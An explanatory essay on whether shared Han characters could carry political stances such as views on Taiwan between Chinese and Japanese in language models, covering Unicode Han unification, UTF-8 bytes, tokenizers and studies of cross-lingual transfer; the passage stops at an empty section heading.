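# Does shared Han script carry political stances between Chinese and Japanese in language models?

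## Written Chinese, written Japanese and the question to be answered

Chinese and Japanese are unrelated languages that share much of their writing. Both use Han characters, which originated in China and are called hanzi in Chinese and kanji in Japanese. A Chinese reader who knows no Japanese can often work out the topic of a Japanese headline, but will sometimes get it badly wrong. For example, 手紙 means "letter" in Japanese and "toilet paper" in Mandarin.

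Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text in both languages. A model might therefore learn a political position from Chinese text and repeat it in Japanese because the two languages are written partly in the same characters. For example, publications in mainland China routinely describe Taiwan as part of China, while most Japanese publications do not. If a Japanese user asks about Taiwan and gets the mainland's answer, shared script is one possible reason, but some others seem at least as plausible.

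### How Japanese came to use Chinese characters

Mandarin and Cantonese belong to the Sinitic branch of the Sino-Tibetan family. Japanese belongs to the small Japonic family, along with the Ryukyuan languages of Okinawa and the neighbouring islands. Linguists have found no common ancestor for the two families.

Japanese was first written in characters borrowed from Chinese. Yasuoka and Yasuoka (安岡 and 安岡), in *日本・中国・台湾・香港・韓国の常用漢字と漢字コード*, a Kyoto University survey of the standard characters of East Asia, describe how scribes of the Nara and Heian periods (the eighth to twelfth centuries) adapted the characters to a language with a completely different sound system. They used some characters for their meaning, reading 山, "mountain", as the native word *yama* instead of the borrowed *san*. They also used characters only for their sound, as in the place name Nara, 奈良. Writing everything in characters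 was awkward, and the sound-spellings developed into two syllabaries, hiragana and katakana, together called kana.

In a modern Japanese sentence, kanji supply most nouns and the stems of most verbs, hiragana supply the endings and grammatical particles, and katakana mostly supply foreign words. So the grammar is written largely in kana, which Chinese does not use, and the overlap with Chinese is in the content words. Each kana set has 48 basic signs, and many Japanese people know more than 3,000 kanji, according to *Distance maps between Japanese kanji characters based on hierarchical optimal transport* (2023).

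Those words are often Chinese too. Japanese borrowed heavily from Chinese between the fifth and ninth centuries, and words of Chinese origin or built from Chinese elements now make up about 60% of a modern dictionary, though only 18–20% of ordinary speech. Their share is higher in formal writing. In the nineteenth century, Japanese writers coined or repurposed character compounds for Western ideas, such as 社会 (society) and 経済 (economy), and Chinese then borrowed many of them. Political prose is full of such words, so it is one of the kinds of writing in which the two languages look most alike.

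### Two separate reforms

Yasuoka and Yasuoka write that Japanese characters were changing in a different direction from Chinese ones by the Edo period (1603–1868) at the latest. After the Second World War, both governments made the difference official policy. Japan's cabinet issued a list of 1,850 kanji in 1946 and fixed their printed shapes in 1949. Many were simpler than the old shapes, and Japanese speakers call these *shinjitai*, "new character forms". A list of 1,945 followed in 1981, and the current table, *常用漢字表* (2010), has 2,136. It is a guideline for laws, newspapers and broadcasting, and does not cover specialist fields or personal writing.

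China went further, abolishing many variant characters in 1955 and publishing a scheme of 515 simplified characters and 54 simplified components in 1956. Because components recur inside other characters, the general list of 1964 had more than 2,200 simplified characters. The reformers adopted handwritten shapes (書 became 书), cut away parts (飛 became 飞) and merged characters that sounded alike (發 "to send out" and 髮 "hair" both became 发). A second round in 1977 was so unpopular that the government withdrew it in 1986. The State Council (2013), China's cabinet, issued the current list of 8,105 characters.

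Singapore adopted the same forms, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau kept the older ones. Chinese now has two standard character sets, Simplified and Traditional. The split follows a political border, but it might not have, because the Nationalist government that later moved to Taiwan published 324 simplified characters of its own in 1935. It dropped them a year later after opposition within the party.

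Modern kanji fall between Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. Japan and mainland China both simplified 學, 國 and 體 to 学, 国 and 体. Japan kept the traditional forms 電 and 時, which the mainland shortened to 电 and 时. Japan and the mainland simplified 氣 differently, to 気 and 气 respectively. Japan also shortened 佛 to 仏, while the mainland kept it. Many of the most common characters, such as 山 and 人, are the same in all three sets. The worst trouble comes from mergers, where one simplified character replaces several traditional ones. The mainland uses 干 for the original 干, for 乾 "dry" and for 幹 "trunk", and Yasuoka and Yasuoka call the resulting mismatch with the other countries hopeless.

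### Three senses of "related"

Chinese and Japanese are related through borrowed vocabulary, not through common descent or similar grammar. Chinese puts the verb before its object and barely inflects anything, while Japanese puts the verb last and marks tense, politeness and negation with endings. Japanese grammar is much closer to that of Korean, although attempts to prove that Japanese and Korean share an ancestor have not convinced most linguists.

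Script can vary independently of all three. The last column of the table gives the written form of "Taiwan's economy" in each language.

| Language | Descent | Vocabulary from Chinese | Grammar | Script today | "Taiwan's economy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, mainland China and Singapore | Sinitic | Native | Verb before object, almost no inflection | Simplified | 台湾的经济 |
| Mandarin, Taiwan | Sinitic | Native | The same | Traditional | 台灣的經濟 |
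| Cantonese, Hong Kong and Macau | Sinitic | Native | Close to Mandarin | Traditional, with some extra characters | 台灣嘅經濟 |
| Japanese | Japonic | About 60% of dictionary words | Verb last, endings and particles | Kanji and kana | 台湾の経済 |
| Korean | Koreanic | About 57% of the standard dictionary (other estimates run from 30% to 70%) | Close to Japanese | Hangul, the Korean alphabet; characters now rare | 대만의 경제 |
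| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | About 3,000 borrowed word-elements | Verb before object, no inflection, modifiers after the noun | Latin letters | kinh tế Đài Loan |

Every entry in the column uses the same word for "economy". Korean *gyeongje* and Vietnamese *kinh tế* are local pronunciations of 經濟, but their written forms don't show it. In the Japanese phrase, 台湾 is identical to the Simplified Chinese form, but 経済 matches neither the Simplified nor the Traditional form.

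Korean is a useful comparison because its grammar and share of Chinese loanwords are broadly similar to those of Japanese, but it is written without Chinese characters. If a stance carried over from Chinese to Japanese but not to Korean, that would be some evidence that the shared script plays a role, while an equal effect in both languages would be evidence against it. Neither result would be conclusive, because models are trained on different amounts and kinds of text in Japanese and Korean.

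### How a model comes to have a stance

Before a model receives any text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be several characters, one character or part of one. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the token that came next more probable. It does this by minimising −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This formula has no term for truth or politics. If most of the training texts continue a phrase about Taiwan in one way, the model will tend to continue it that way too. The formula also does not separate languages, and the model uses the same parameters for Chinese and Japanese.

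A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is often several thousand entries long. If 台湾 is a single token, it has the same starting embedding in Chinese and Japanese sentences, so training on Chinese text changes the numbers that Japanese text will use. The model's later layers revise the vector based on the surrounding tokens, so it may then differ between the two languages. Tokens with no characters in common, such as 経済 and 경제, can also end up with similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. Researchers usually measure how similar two vectors u and v are by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

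Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, selected body of material. Developers may supply example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), reward the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or supply pairs of answers and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse (direct preference optimization). These methods turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and developers can also use them to shift its politics deliberately. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) used English party manifestos and preference optimization to push two models to the left or the right. A company can fine-tune a model that another company has released, and the resulting derivative model may keep much of what the original developer trained into it.

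A stance is the side a model takes on a political statement across several wordings. The wordings matter because a model may agree with a sentence and then reject it after a small change in the instructions. Weeber and colleagues therefore count only "systematic and robust" preferences as opinions. They drew 30 answers for each wording, classified each answer as agreement or disagreement, and kept the six of fifteen models that passed at least half of their consistency tests on average. Their left–right scale suits the European election questions they used, but it suits East Asia less well because a view on who owns an island does not belong clearly to the left or the right. For such questions it is simpler to score each statement separately, as the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, which gives a number between −1 and +1.

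### A gap is not a transfer

A hypothetical model might score +0.6 on a statement in Chinese and −0.2 on the same statement in Japanese. The 0.8 gap means the model answers differently in the two languages, but it doesn't show whether either language influenced the other. The model may simply have learned its Chinese answers from Chinese newspapers and its Japanese answers from Japanese newspapers.

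Suppose someone then trains the model further, only on Chinese text that supports the statement. The Chinese score rises to +0.9 and the Japanese score rises by 0.3 to +0.1. The change in Japanese is transfer, meaning a change in one language caused by training in another. The gap between the two scores is still 0.8, so measuring only the gap would miss it. To confirm the cause, one would also train a second copy of the original model on the same amount of Chinese text about something else, and subtract any change in that copy's Japanese score.

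*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) places models on a political compass, a chart with one economic and one social axis, in 14 languages. Changing the language often shifts a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The study treats language as a factor in the measurement and does not interpret these shifts as culturally adapted political reasoning. The same caution applies to the script gap, the difference in a model's stance when the same Chinese sentence is written in Traditional rather than Simplified characters.

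Matching answers are no better as evidence. Weeber and colleagues point out that a model could have separate opinions in each language that happen to agree, by chance or because of how its developer finished training it. They therefore trained their two models only in English and also tested them in German, French, Spanish and Italian, where the opinions shifted almost as they had in English. They had left open whether this would happen, and they present it as an obstacle for anyone who wants a model's opinions to fit the society behind each language. A stance that crosses between languages without anyone intending it is called a leak, and this is the worrying case for Chinese and Japanese.

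### What could carry a stance across

Political stances in Chinese text could reach a model's Japanese answers in four main ways. The first is through shared tokens, if training on Chinese changes numbers that the model also uses for Japanese. Unicode's Han unification policy increases the number of shared tokens by giving one code to a character that the two countries draw slightly differently. The second is through shared meaning, if the model represents a statement similarly in every language and attaches its stance to that representation. This would not require any common characters. The third is through provenance cues, features such as Simplified characters that indicate where a text probably came from. These could lead a model to answer as writers from that place would, but could bring mainland positions into Japanese only where the Japanese text resembles mainland writing. The fourth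 is through reused models or data, if the developer of a Japanese system started from a Chinese model or trained on text that a Chinese model had written. The Japanese system could then show the same stances without transferring them between languages itself.

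## What Unicode and tokenizers make the same, and what they keep apart

A text model receives characters as numbers, not shapes. Two sets of decisions determine whether 国 gets the same number in a Chinese newspaper as in a Japanese one. An international committee made the first set around 1990, when it drew up the list of Han characters for Unicode, the standard that nearly all software now uses to store text. Developers make the second set when they build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

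### How Unicode decides what counts as one character

By the 1980s, China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea had each numbered their characters separately, so the same number could stand for different characters. In *インターネット時代の文字コード*, a public lecture at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, Miyazawa (宮澤, 2011) gives the example of two bytes, E6 and B9. (A byte is eight binary digits, which programmers usually write as two base-16 digits.) The pair stands for 貉, a kind of badger, in one older Japanese encoding, for 羚, a kind of antelope, in another, and for the letter æ followed by a raised 1 in a Western European encoding.

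Han unification was the attempt to replace the national lists with a single one. The Unicode Consortium's *Han Unification History* traces it to databases that Xerox began in 1986 and Apple in 1988. Experts from China, Japan and Korea joined over the next few years. They started from a Chinese draft that already incorporated Unicode's own draft, and checked it against rules that Miyazawa and other Japanese delegates had developed. They finished in March 1992 with a list of about 20,900 characters.

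The Unicode Consortium describes written forms along three axes: meaning (x), abstract shape (y), and typographic detail (z), such as whether two strokes touch. In its examples, 說 "speak" and 貓 "cat" differ on the x-axis. 貓 and 猫 both mean "cat" but have different components on the left, so they differ on the y-axis. 說 and 説 differ only in the direction of two short strokes, which is a z-axis difference.

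The aim was to give separate code points to forms that differ in meaning or abstract shape, and to merge forms that differ only in detail. The committee compared forms in pairs. Two forms with unrelated origins got separate code points however similar they looked, as with 土 "earth" and 士 "scholar". So did any two forms that at least one of the main national standards listed separately. For the remaining pairs, the committee compared the number of components, their arrangement, their internal structure and the radical, which is the component dictionaries use to file a character. Pairs that differed in any of these got two code points, and the rest got one.

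The test against national standards is called the source separation rule. It was meant to let files be converted from a national standard to Unicode and back without changing. Japan's standard listed six forms of the character for "sword", so Unicode has all six, although the committee would probably have merged two of them otherwise. The rule also accounts for many Z-variants, which are pairs such as 說 and 説 that differ only on the z-axis but have separate code points. 說 is the usual form in Taiwan and 説 the usual form in Japan, so this character has different code points in Traditional Chinese and Japanese text because of an accident in the older standards. The Consortium admits that some other Z-variants are mistakes. In 1992 the committee stopped applying the rule to new additions.

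### Why Japan shares 国 with the mainland

Unification did not merge 國 and 国. They mean the same thing, but the frame encloses 或 in the first and 玉 in the second. That is a difference in abstract shape, so they have separate code points, U+570B and U+56FD (U+ marks a Unicode number in base 16). China had a separate standard for Simplified and for Traditional forms, and Unicode kept the forms separate wherever they differed.

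Japan and mainland China share the character 国 because both governments chose that form in their postwar reforms and Unicode gave it a single code point. Unicode doesn't always merge characters that look the same. Latin A and Greek Α, for example, have different code points. If Unicode had separated hanzi and kanji in the same way, Chinese and Japanese text would have no Han characters in common in a language model's input.

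Unification occasionally gives a single code point to characters that readers would consider different. Miyazawa points out that 芸 is the Japanese short form of 藝 "art", an old and unrelated character, and a simplified form used in China for another character, all with the same code point. China's short form of 藝 is 艺, so a Chinese sentence containing 芸 is more likely to be about plants than about the arts. A model still starts from the same code point as it does for the 芸 in Japanese 芸術 "art".

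Unicode also has two ways of recording finer distinctions, though neither is common in political prose. The first is compatibility characters, which are mostly duplicates kept for compatibility with older standards. South Korea's standard, for example, had 268 extra copies of characters with more than one pronunciation. Many programs remove these duplicates by normalising text, which means replacing equivalent codes with one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's Q&A page *Chinese and Japanese* explains that a variant of 器 "vessel" permitted in Japanese personal names changes from U+FA38 to the everyday U+5668. The second is variation sequences, in which an ordinary character is followed by an invisible code that specifies a particular shape. Normalisation keeps this code, so a tokenizer receives it as an extra code after the character.

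### The objections in Japan

Han unification was unpopular in Japan. *The quarrels over ISO 10646* (alvestrand.no) calls it the main complaint against the international standard that shares Unicode's character list. In 1993, a Japanese electronics association published a pamphlet whose title translates roughly as "We are worried about the future system of character codes".

Part of the objection was technical. Ohta (1995) argued in *Character Sets ISO-10646 and ISO-10646-J-1* that software needed extra information about whether Han text was Chinese, Japanese or Korean to display it well enough for daily use. Ohta thought this made documents that mixed the three languages impractical, and strongly discouraged using the new code. The Unicode Consortium replies that regional differences mostly fall within the normal range of each typographic tradition. For example, the component for "grass"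 has four strokes in Taiwan and three in Japan, and readers in both places recognise it. The Consortium concedes that some Chinese shapes look unfamiliar to Japanese readers, and recommends a Japanese font for Japanese text.

The louder complaint was about names. Ogata (尾方, 2002), in *「JIS漢字問題」を読む*, follows the argument from a magazine article in October 1995 through a campaign by the Japan Writers' Association. The novelist Yoshimeki Haruhiko, a leader of the campaign, insisted that 吉, the first character of his name, was a different character when its top half was 土 instead of 士. Toyoshima Masayuki, a member of the committee that revised Japan's national standard, pointed to a seventeenth-century edition of the *Man'yōshū*, an early collection of Japanese poetry, which mixes the two forms indiscriminately. Yoshimeki's side asked what an old book had to do with modern surnames. Toyoshima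 answered that anyone who saw no connection was in effect claiming that the kanji tradition was already dead. Cherlin (2000) quotes a similar worry, about the names of Koreans living in Japan, on the Consortium's mailing list.

The defenders seem to have the stronger argument here. Ogata notes that any code has to treat some shapes as the same unless it numbers every form anyone has ever used. Japan's own standard had merged the two forms of 吉 before Unicode existed. Unicode has since given the form with 土 its own code point, U+20BB7.

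Critics also asked who had made the decision. The Consortium's founders were mostly North American companies and wanted a code of at most 65,536 numbers, which left little room for duplicates. In a technical note that gives a personal view, Whistler (2023) replies that delegates from Japan, Korea, China and other countries did the major work and fully agreed on which characters were the same. A code with separate Chinese and Japanese copies would also need tables of equivalents before software could search it. Miyazawa doubts that any rule could satisfy everyone, since the great dictionaries disagree, and considers the preoccupation with tiny differences a waste of intellectual effort.

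Most of these objections were about how characters look on the page, which is not part of a text model's input. Ohta's objection, that a Han character carries no mark of its language, is the relevant one here. Without that property, Chinese and Japanese text could not share tokens. The Consortium compares asking whether a character is Chinese or Japanese to asking whether "a" is an English or a French letter. It advises looking for kana in the surrounding text to tell the two languages apart, and a language model can learn to do the same.

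### Seven political words

The practical effect varies from word to word:

| Meaning | Simplified | Traditional | Japanese | The Japanese form matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 台湾 | 台灣 | 台湾 | Simplified |
| China | 中国 | 中國 | 中国 | Simplified |
| Independence | 独立 | 獨立 | 独立 | Simplified |
| Unification | 统一 | 統一 | 統一 | Traditional |
| Chinese (of the nation or civilisation) | 中华 | 中華 | 中華 | Traditional |
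| Sovereignty | 主权 | 主權 | 主権 | Neither |
| Democracy | 民主 | 民主 | 民主 | Both |

Japanese has the same written form as Simplified Chinese for four of the seven words and the same form as Traditional for three. The two Chinese standards agree on only one. Of the 14 Japanese characters, 11 match Simplified and 10 match Traditional, while the two Chinese standards agree on 8. These words are not a fair sample, because most characters are the same in Simplified and Traditional, but they show that a stance tied to tokens need not carry over to Japanese equally for every word. Chinese text about Taiwan's "independence" might affect the Japanese word directly, while mainland text about "unification" would mostly use a form that Japanese lacks.

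The table also leaves out some complications. Writers in Taiwan use both 台灣 and the more formal 臺灣, which shares no character with Japanese 台湾. Words written with the same characters can also differ in meaning. The Unicode Consortium notes that 中国 in Japanese can mean either China or Chūgoku, the western end of Japan's main island. 中国銀行 can refer to either the Bank of China or a regional bank in Okayama.

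### From characters to bytes

Computers usually store Unicode text in an encoding called UTF-8, which uses between one and four bytes for each character. Common Han characters take three. The number of 国, U+56FD, is 0101011011111101 in binary. UTF-8 cuts this into groups of four, six and six digits, 0101, 011011 and 111101, and puts a fixed marker in front of each group:

1110**0101** 10**011011** 10**111101** = E5 9B BD

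The same procedure gives these results for the characters that differ in "China", "Taiwan" and "sovereignty":

| Character | Where it is standard | Code point | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 国 | Simplified, Japanese | U+56FD | E5 9B BD |
| 國 | Traditional | U+570B | E5 9C 8B |
| 湾 | Simplified, Japanese | U+6E7E | E6 B9 BE |
| 灣 | Traditional | U+7063 | E7 81 A3 |
| 权 | Simplified | U+6743 | E6 9D 83 |
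| 權 | Traditional | U+6B0A | E6 AC 8A |
| 権 | Japanese | U+6A29 | E6 A8 A9 |

国 and 國 both begin with E5, and the three forms of "right" or "power" in the last rows all begin with E6. A shared first byte doesn't show that characters are related, because it contains only the first four binary digits of the code point. E5 begins all 4,096 code points from U+5000 to U+5FFF, including those for 好 "good" and 坏 "bad". Every character in Unicode's main Han block starts with one of six bytes, E4 to E9. If the characters were equally common, identifying one would take about 14.4 bits of information, and the first byte would supply at most 2.6 of them.

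The second byte narrows the choice to 64 code points, which sometimes have related meanings because Unicode ordered the main block like a traditional dictionary, by radical and then by number of strokes. Miyazawa's bytes E6 B9, which stood for "badger" and "antelope" in the older encodings, are the first two bytes of 湾 "bay", 湖 "lake" and 湯 "hot water" in UTF-8. All three characters have the water radical. The Traditional form 灣 also has it, but has so many strokes that it comes near the end of the water characters and shares its first two bytes with 火 "fire" and 災 "disaster".

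UTF-8 bytes also don't describe a character's parts. A reader can see that 国 and 國 have the same outer frame, and researchers can give a model this information by breaking characters into components or strokes, as *Chinese-Japanese Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Using Sub-character Level Information* (2019) did for translation.

### From bytes to tokens

Most models combine bytes into larger units. In byte-pair encoding, the most common way of building a tokenizer, the vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often 100,000 entries or more. In a sample with plenty of Chinese and Japanese, E5 and 9B might merge first, and the result might then merge with BD to make 国. Then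 中 and 国 might merge to make 中国. The finished tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to any text.

OpenAI's tokenizers and those of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 start from bytes in this way. Gemma's starts from whole characters and uses bytes only for characters missing from its vocabulary. Both methods give much the same result for common characters. 国 and 國 become separate tokens, each with its own number and embedding, and neither token retains the E5 byte that the characters share. The two embeddings start as unrelated random vectors. Training can bring them together, as it can with 経済 and 경제, but the shared byte doesn't help.

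If a character was too rare in the sample, its bytes never fully merged, and the model receives it in two, three or four pieces. This probably happens to the form of 吉 with 土 on top, whose high code point takes four bytes in UTF-8, F0 A0 AE B7. A shared first byte reaches the model only when a character is split in this way, and it carries little information on its own because so many unrelated characters begin with it. These byte fragments take up little of the vocabulary, however. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) reports that almost all tokens in practice are valid sequences of characters, and that many are recognisable words.

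Words with the same code points in Chinese and Japanese can share a token, but do not always. Frequent words often get a token of their own, so the two languages may share a token for the whole of 台湾, not just for each character. But neither language puts spaces between words, so a merge can run past the end of a word. "Taiwan's economy" in Japanese, 台湾の経済, could become 台湾 + の + 経済. If the sequence 台湾の was frequent enough in the sample, the phrase could instead become 台湾の + 経済, which does not contain the token 台湾.

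The sample also determines how many Han characters get their own token. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) built vocabularies from Chinese text in characters and in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Mandarin. Its four character-based vocabularies range from 2,378 to 4,515 distinct single Han characters. China's official list has 8,105 characters, so even the highest count, in a vocabulary for Chinese alone, leaves many without their own token. Commercial vocabularies must also cover dozens of other languages but are usually larger, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many Han characters they contain.

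### Measuring the overlap

There are two usual ways to measure how many tokens two languages share. One is to count the distinct tokens that appear in text from both languages, the set that *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) defines as overlap. The drawback is that every token counts equally, so a comma, a digit, a stray E5 byte and the word 台湾 each add one to the total.

*Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (2023) compares how often each token occurs instead. A common formula for such a comparison is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p(t) and q(t) are the shares of token t in the Chinese and the Japanese text, and m(t) is the average of the two, the divergence is

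½ Σ p(t) log₂(p(t)/m(t)) + ½ Σ q(t) log₂(q(t)/m(t))

The divergence is 0 when the two texts use the same tokens equally often and 1 when they share none, so a lower value means more overlap. Kana limit how low it can go for Chinese and Japanese. If half the tokens in a Japanese text were kana, and the other half were Han tokens with the same relative frequencies as in the Chinese text, the divergence would still be about 0.31. The content words could therefore overlap almost completely even when the divergence for the whole text is moderate.

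The rate of shared tokens also depends on the text. In the 2019 translation study, choosing different sentences was enough to produce Chinese-Japanese datasets with different rates. Political prose will probably have a higher rate than everyday conversation because it uses many compounds found in both languages.

*Hyperpolyglot LLMs* reports a mean overlap of 60.4% between the vocabularies of six models, much of it consisting of Latin letters. This figure does not measure how many tokens Chinese and Japanese share. The paper also observes that the vocabulary of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, does not cover Japanese. Any tokens BLOOM has for the kanji in a Japanese sentence must therefore have come almost entirely from Chinese text, so the overlap for those words is close to total.

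Vocabulary size also doesn't show how many Han tokens a model has or how much Chinese and Japanese overlap in them. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 entries, Llama 3's 128,000, Qwen2.5's 152,000 and Gemma 3's 262,000. A vocabulary that a Japanese developer builds mainly from Japanese text can be smaller and still contain more kanji words. It will probably have few tokens for forms that Japanese does not use, such as 统 and 权, so Simplified text would break into bytes where the two scripts differ.

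OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and Meta all publish the vocabularies of these tokenizers, so anyone can count the Han entries and run a tokenizer over matching Chinese and Japanese articles. For political stances, running a model's tokenizer on the seven words in the table, each in a full sentence, may be more informative than an overall percentage. It would show whether 台湾 is one token in both languages, and whether it is still a separate token when の follows it.

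## The view that shared tokens carry stances

If Chinese and Japanese text share an embedding for 台湾, pretraining on mainland Chinese newspapers adjusts that embedding to help the model predict mainland text. The model's representation of a Japanese sentence containing 台湾 could then include some of the mainland's political position from the first step of processing.

### How training in one language changes answers in another

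Suppose a developer takes one small training step on a Chinese text, and s measures how strongly the model agrees with some Japanese statement. Write eₜ for the embedding of token t, W for all the model's other parameters, L for the loss on the Chinese text (the quantity that training minimises) and η for the size of the step. To a first approximation, the step changes s by

Δs ≈ −η Σₜ (∂s/∂eₜ · ∂L/∂eₜ) − η (∂s/∂W · ∂L/∂W)

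A token contributes to the sum only if both texts contain it, so the sum is zero when the two languages share no tokens. This applies to models with separate input and output embedding tables. Some models use one table for both, which complicates the sum. The last part of the formula remains in either case, because Chinese and Japanese text pass through the same layers.

Training on Chinese could therefore change Japanese answers even if the two languages shared no characters. On this view, shared tokens make the change much larger. They could do this directly, through the sum, and indirectly, because later layers are more likely to process two texts in the same way if both start from the same embeddings.

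This account fits some political terms well. Mainland writers often call Taiwan 台湾省 ("Taiwan Province"), and Japanese has all three characters. If Chinese text teaches a model that 省 often follows 台湾, that continuation may become a little more likely in Japanese too. The account fits whole statements less well, because opposite claims can share the same Han characters. In Japanese, 台湾は中国の一部ではない ("Taiwan is not part of China") differs from the opposite claim only in the kana at the end.

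### Invented facts and two copies of English

The best evidence that shared tokens matter comes from an experiment on facts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model learns in one language from reading something in another. This is very hard to measure with real facts, because nobody can count how often each one appears in a huge training set. They therefore invented 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and had a language model write 200 to 300 short documents about each one in each language.

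They mixed these documents into the pretraining text of new models. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of the two languages, with the count in one language chosen independently of the count in the other. Each of the 16 combinations had 128 facts. After training, the models answered five multiple-choice questions about every fact in each language.

Gaber and colleagues then fitted a straight-line model to the results:

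accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B + ε

N_A and N_B are the numbers of documents in languages A and B about a fact, and ε is the error. β_A is the gain in accuracy from one more document in A, the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from one more document in B. The cross-lingual equivalence score is 100 × β_B/β_A, averaged over both directions. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other language improves accuracy as much as reading it in the language of the question, and 0% means that it doesn't improve accuracy at all.

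In models with 360 million parameters, the score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. For transfer from Arabic to English, the fitted line implies that 1,000 English documents raised accuracy on English questions by 49 percentage points, while 1,000 Arabic documents raised it by 0.3 points. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9% for English and Arabic.

English and Arabic differ in grammar and script, among other things, so this doesn't show that tokens are the problem. To isolate the tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English. They doubled the vocabulary and gave every token in the second copy a new number, so if "dog" was token 500 in the first copy, it was token 66,036 in the second. The copies had the same grammar, meanings and division into tokens. The score was −2.6%, which they treated as zero because the measurement is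 noisy. It was still about zero with 7 billion parameters (−1.5%), and when both copies contained exactly the same ordinary text (−0.1%).

The model learned the same patterns of similarity between words in each copy, and a single linear transformation could map one set of embeddings approximately onto the other. But the model did not place "dog" near its counterpart in the other copy, and facts did not transfer between the copies.

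Gaber and colleagues then restored the connection in two ways. The first was to tie part of each embedding to the matching part of its twin. The score was 8.6% with 20% of the numbers tied, 82.7% with 50%, and 95.8% with 90%. On a second set of facts, about people with common names, the score rose similarly, from 4.0% at 20% to 57.9% at 50%.

The second way was to share some tokens completely and leave the others separate, which is closer to the situation of Chinese and Japanese:

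| Tokens shared by the two copies of English | Equivalence score | Share of running text they cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.6% | 0% |
| 0.1% of the vocabulary | −1.3% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 43.1% | 29% |
| 2% | 59.9% | 50% |
| 8% | 66.9% | 69% |
| 8%, including fewer of the most frequent tokens | 51.7% | 47% |
| 64% | 89.0% | 96% |

When the two copies shared only the 2% most frequent tokens (about 1,300), a document in one copy was worth about 60% of a document in the other. How much of the text the shared tokens cover seems to matter more than how many there are, as the two rows with 8% of the vocabulary show most clearly.

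In a further run, twin tokens started with identical embeddings, but training could change each embedding separately. The score was 78.6%, well below the 99% that Gaber and colleagues got by keeping the embeddings almost entirely tied. The embeddings diverged even though the tokens meant the same thing. Because Unicode gives hanzi and kanji the same code points, Chinese and Japanese can share a single token for 台湾, and if they do, its embedding can't diverge between the two languages.

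The large differences in these experiments are convincing, but the exact scores depend on the method. Gaber and colleagues trained one model per condition and warn against interpreting differences of a few points. The straight line is also an imperfect fit, because a language model learns more from the first few documents about a fact than from later ones. They tried a curve, which fitted better but estimated the score less reliably. With the curve, the score for nearly complete tying stayed high, at 87.7%, but the score for the run with identical starting embeddings fell from 78.6% to 45.1%.

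### Which tokens it helps to share

Sharing token numbers alone had little or no effect on the score in these experiments. When Gaber and colleagues gave both copies of English the same tokens but scrambled their meanings in one copy, the score was again −2.6%. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, the score for English and Arabic rose from 0.9% to 12.6%, compared with only 3.0% when they used a scrambled dictionary. Replacing Russian words with English words of the same meaning raised the score for Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%.

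Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, studied language skills instead of facts. They trained 24 small models, four for each of six language pairs. For each pair, one model shared every token found in both languages, meaning it treated the token as the same in each. Another shared none, a third shared only the half with the most similar meanings, and the fourth shared only the half with the least similar meanings. They then trained each model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in the pair's other language.

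For English and Chinese, accuracy on the Chinese test was 63.3% with all the tokens shared, 60.4% with only the half more similar in meaning, 55.9% with only the less similar half and 36.4% with none. Guessing would give about 33%. Sharing either half helped, but the more similar half helped more, even though it made up only 10–20% of the text.

This seems to conflict with the results from scrambled copies of English, where tokens with different meanings did not help at all. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since judging sentences is a general skill, unlike recalling a fact. The "dissimilar" tokens were also just the lower half of a ranking, so many of them probably had related meanings or uses.

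Kallini and colleagues also found a side effect in the more distant pairs, including English and Chinese. Sharing only the tokens with dissimilar meanings made their representations more alike across the two languages than those of words with similar meanings. All six pairs included English, and many of the useful tokens shared with Chinese were English words inside Chinese text. Chinese and Japanese share far more ordinary vocabulary, so the effect could be larger for them, but this experiment did not test that.

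Counting identical tokens can also underestimate the connection between two languages. *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2025) proposes token alignability, a measure based on how predictably tokens in a text correspond to tokens in its translation. A measure of literal overlap would count Japanese 経済 and Simplified Chinese 经济 as unrelated, but they could align almost perfectly.

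In one set of small multilingual models, alignability predicted how well the ability to label parts of speech transferred between languages with different scripts (a correlation of 0.46, against 0.08 for literal overlap). For languages with the same script, literal overlap was the better predictor (0.65 against 0.52). In two of three larger models of the kind used in chatbots, literal overlap was overall the better predictor of how similarly the model represented translated sentences, and Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that such models may rely more on identical tokens. Chinese and Japanese don't fit clearly into either the same-script or the different-script group because their scripts are partly the same.

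### The problem with partial overlap

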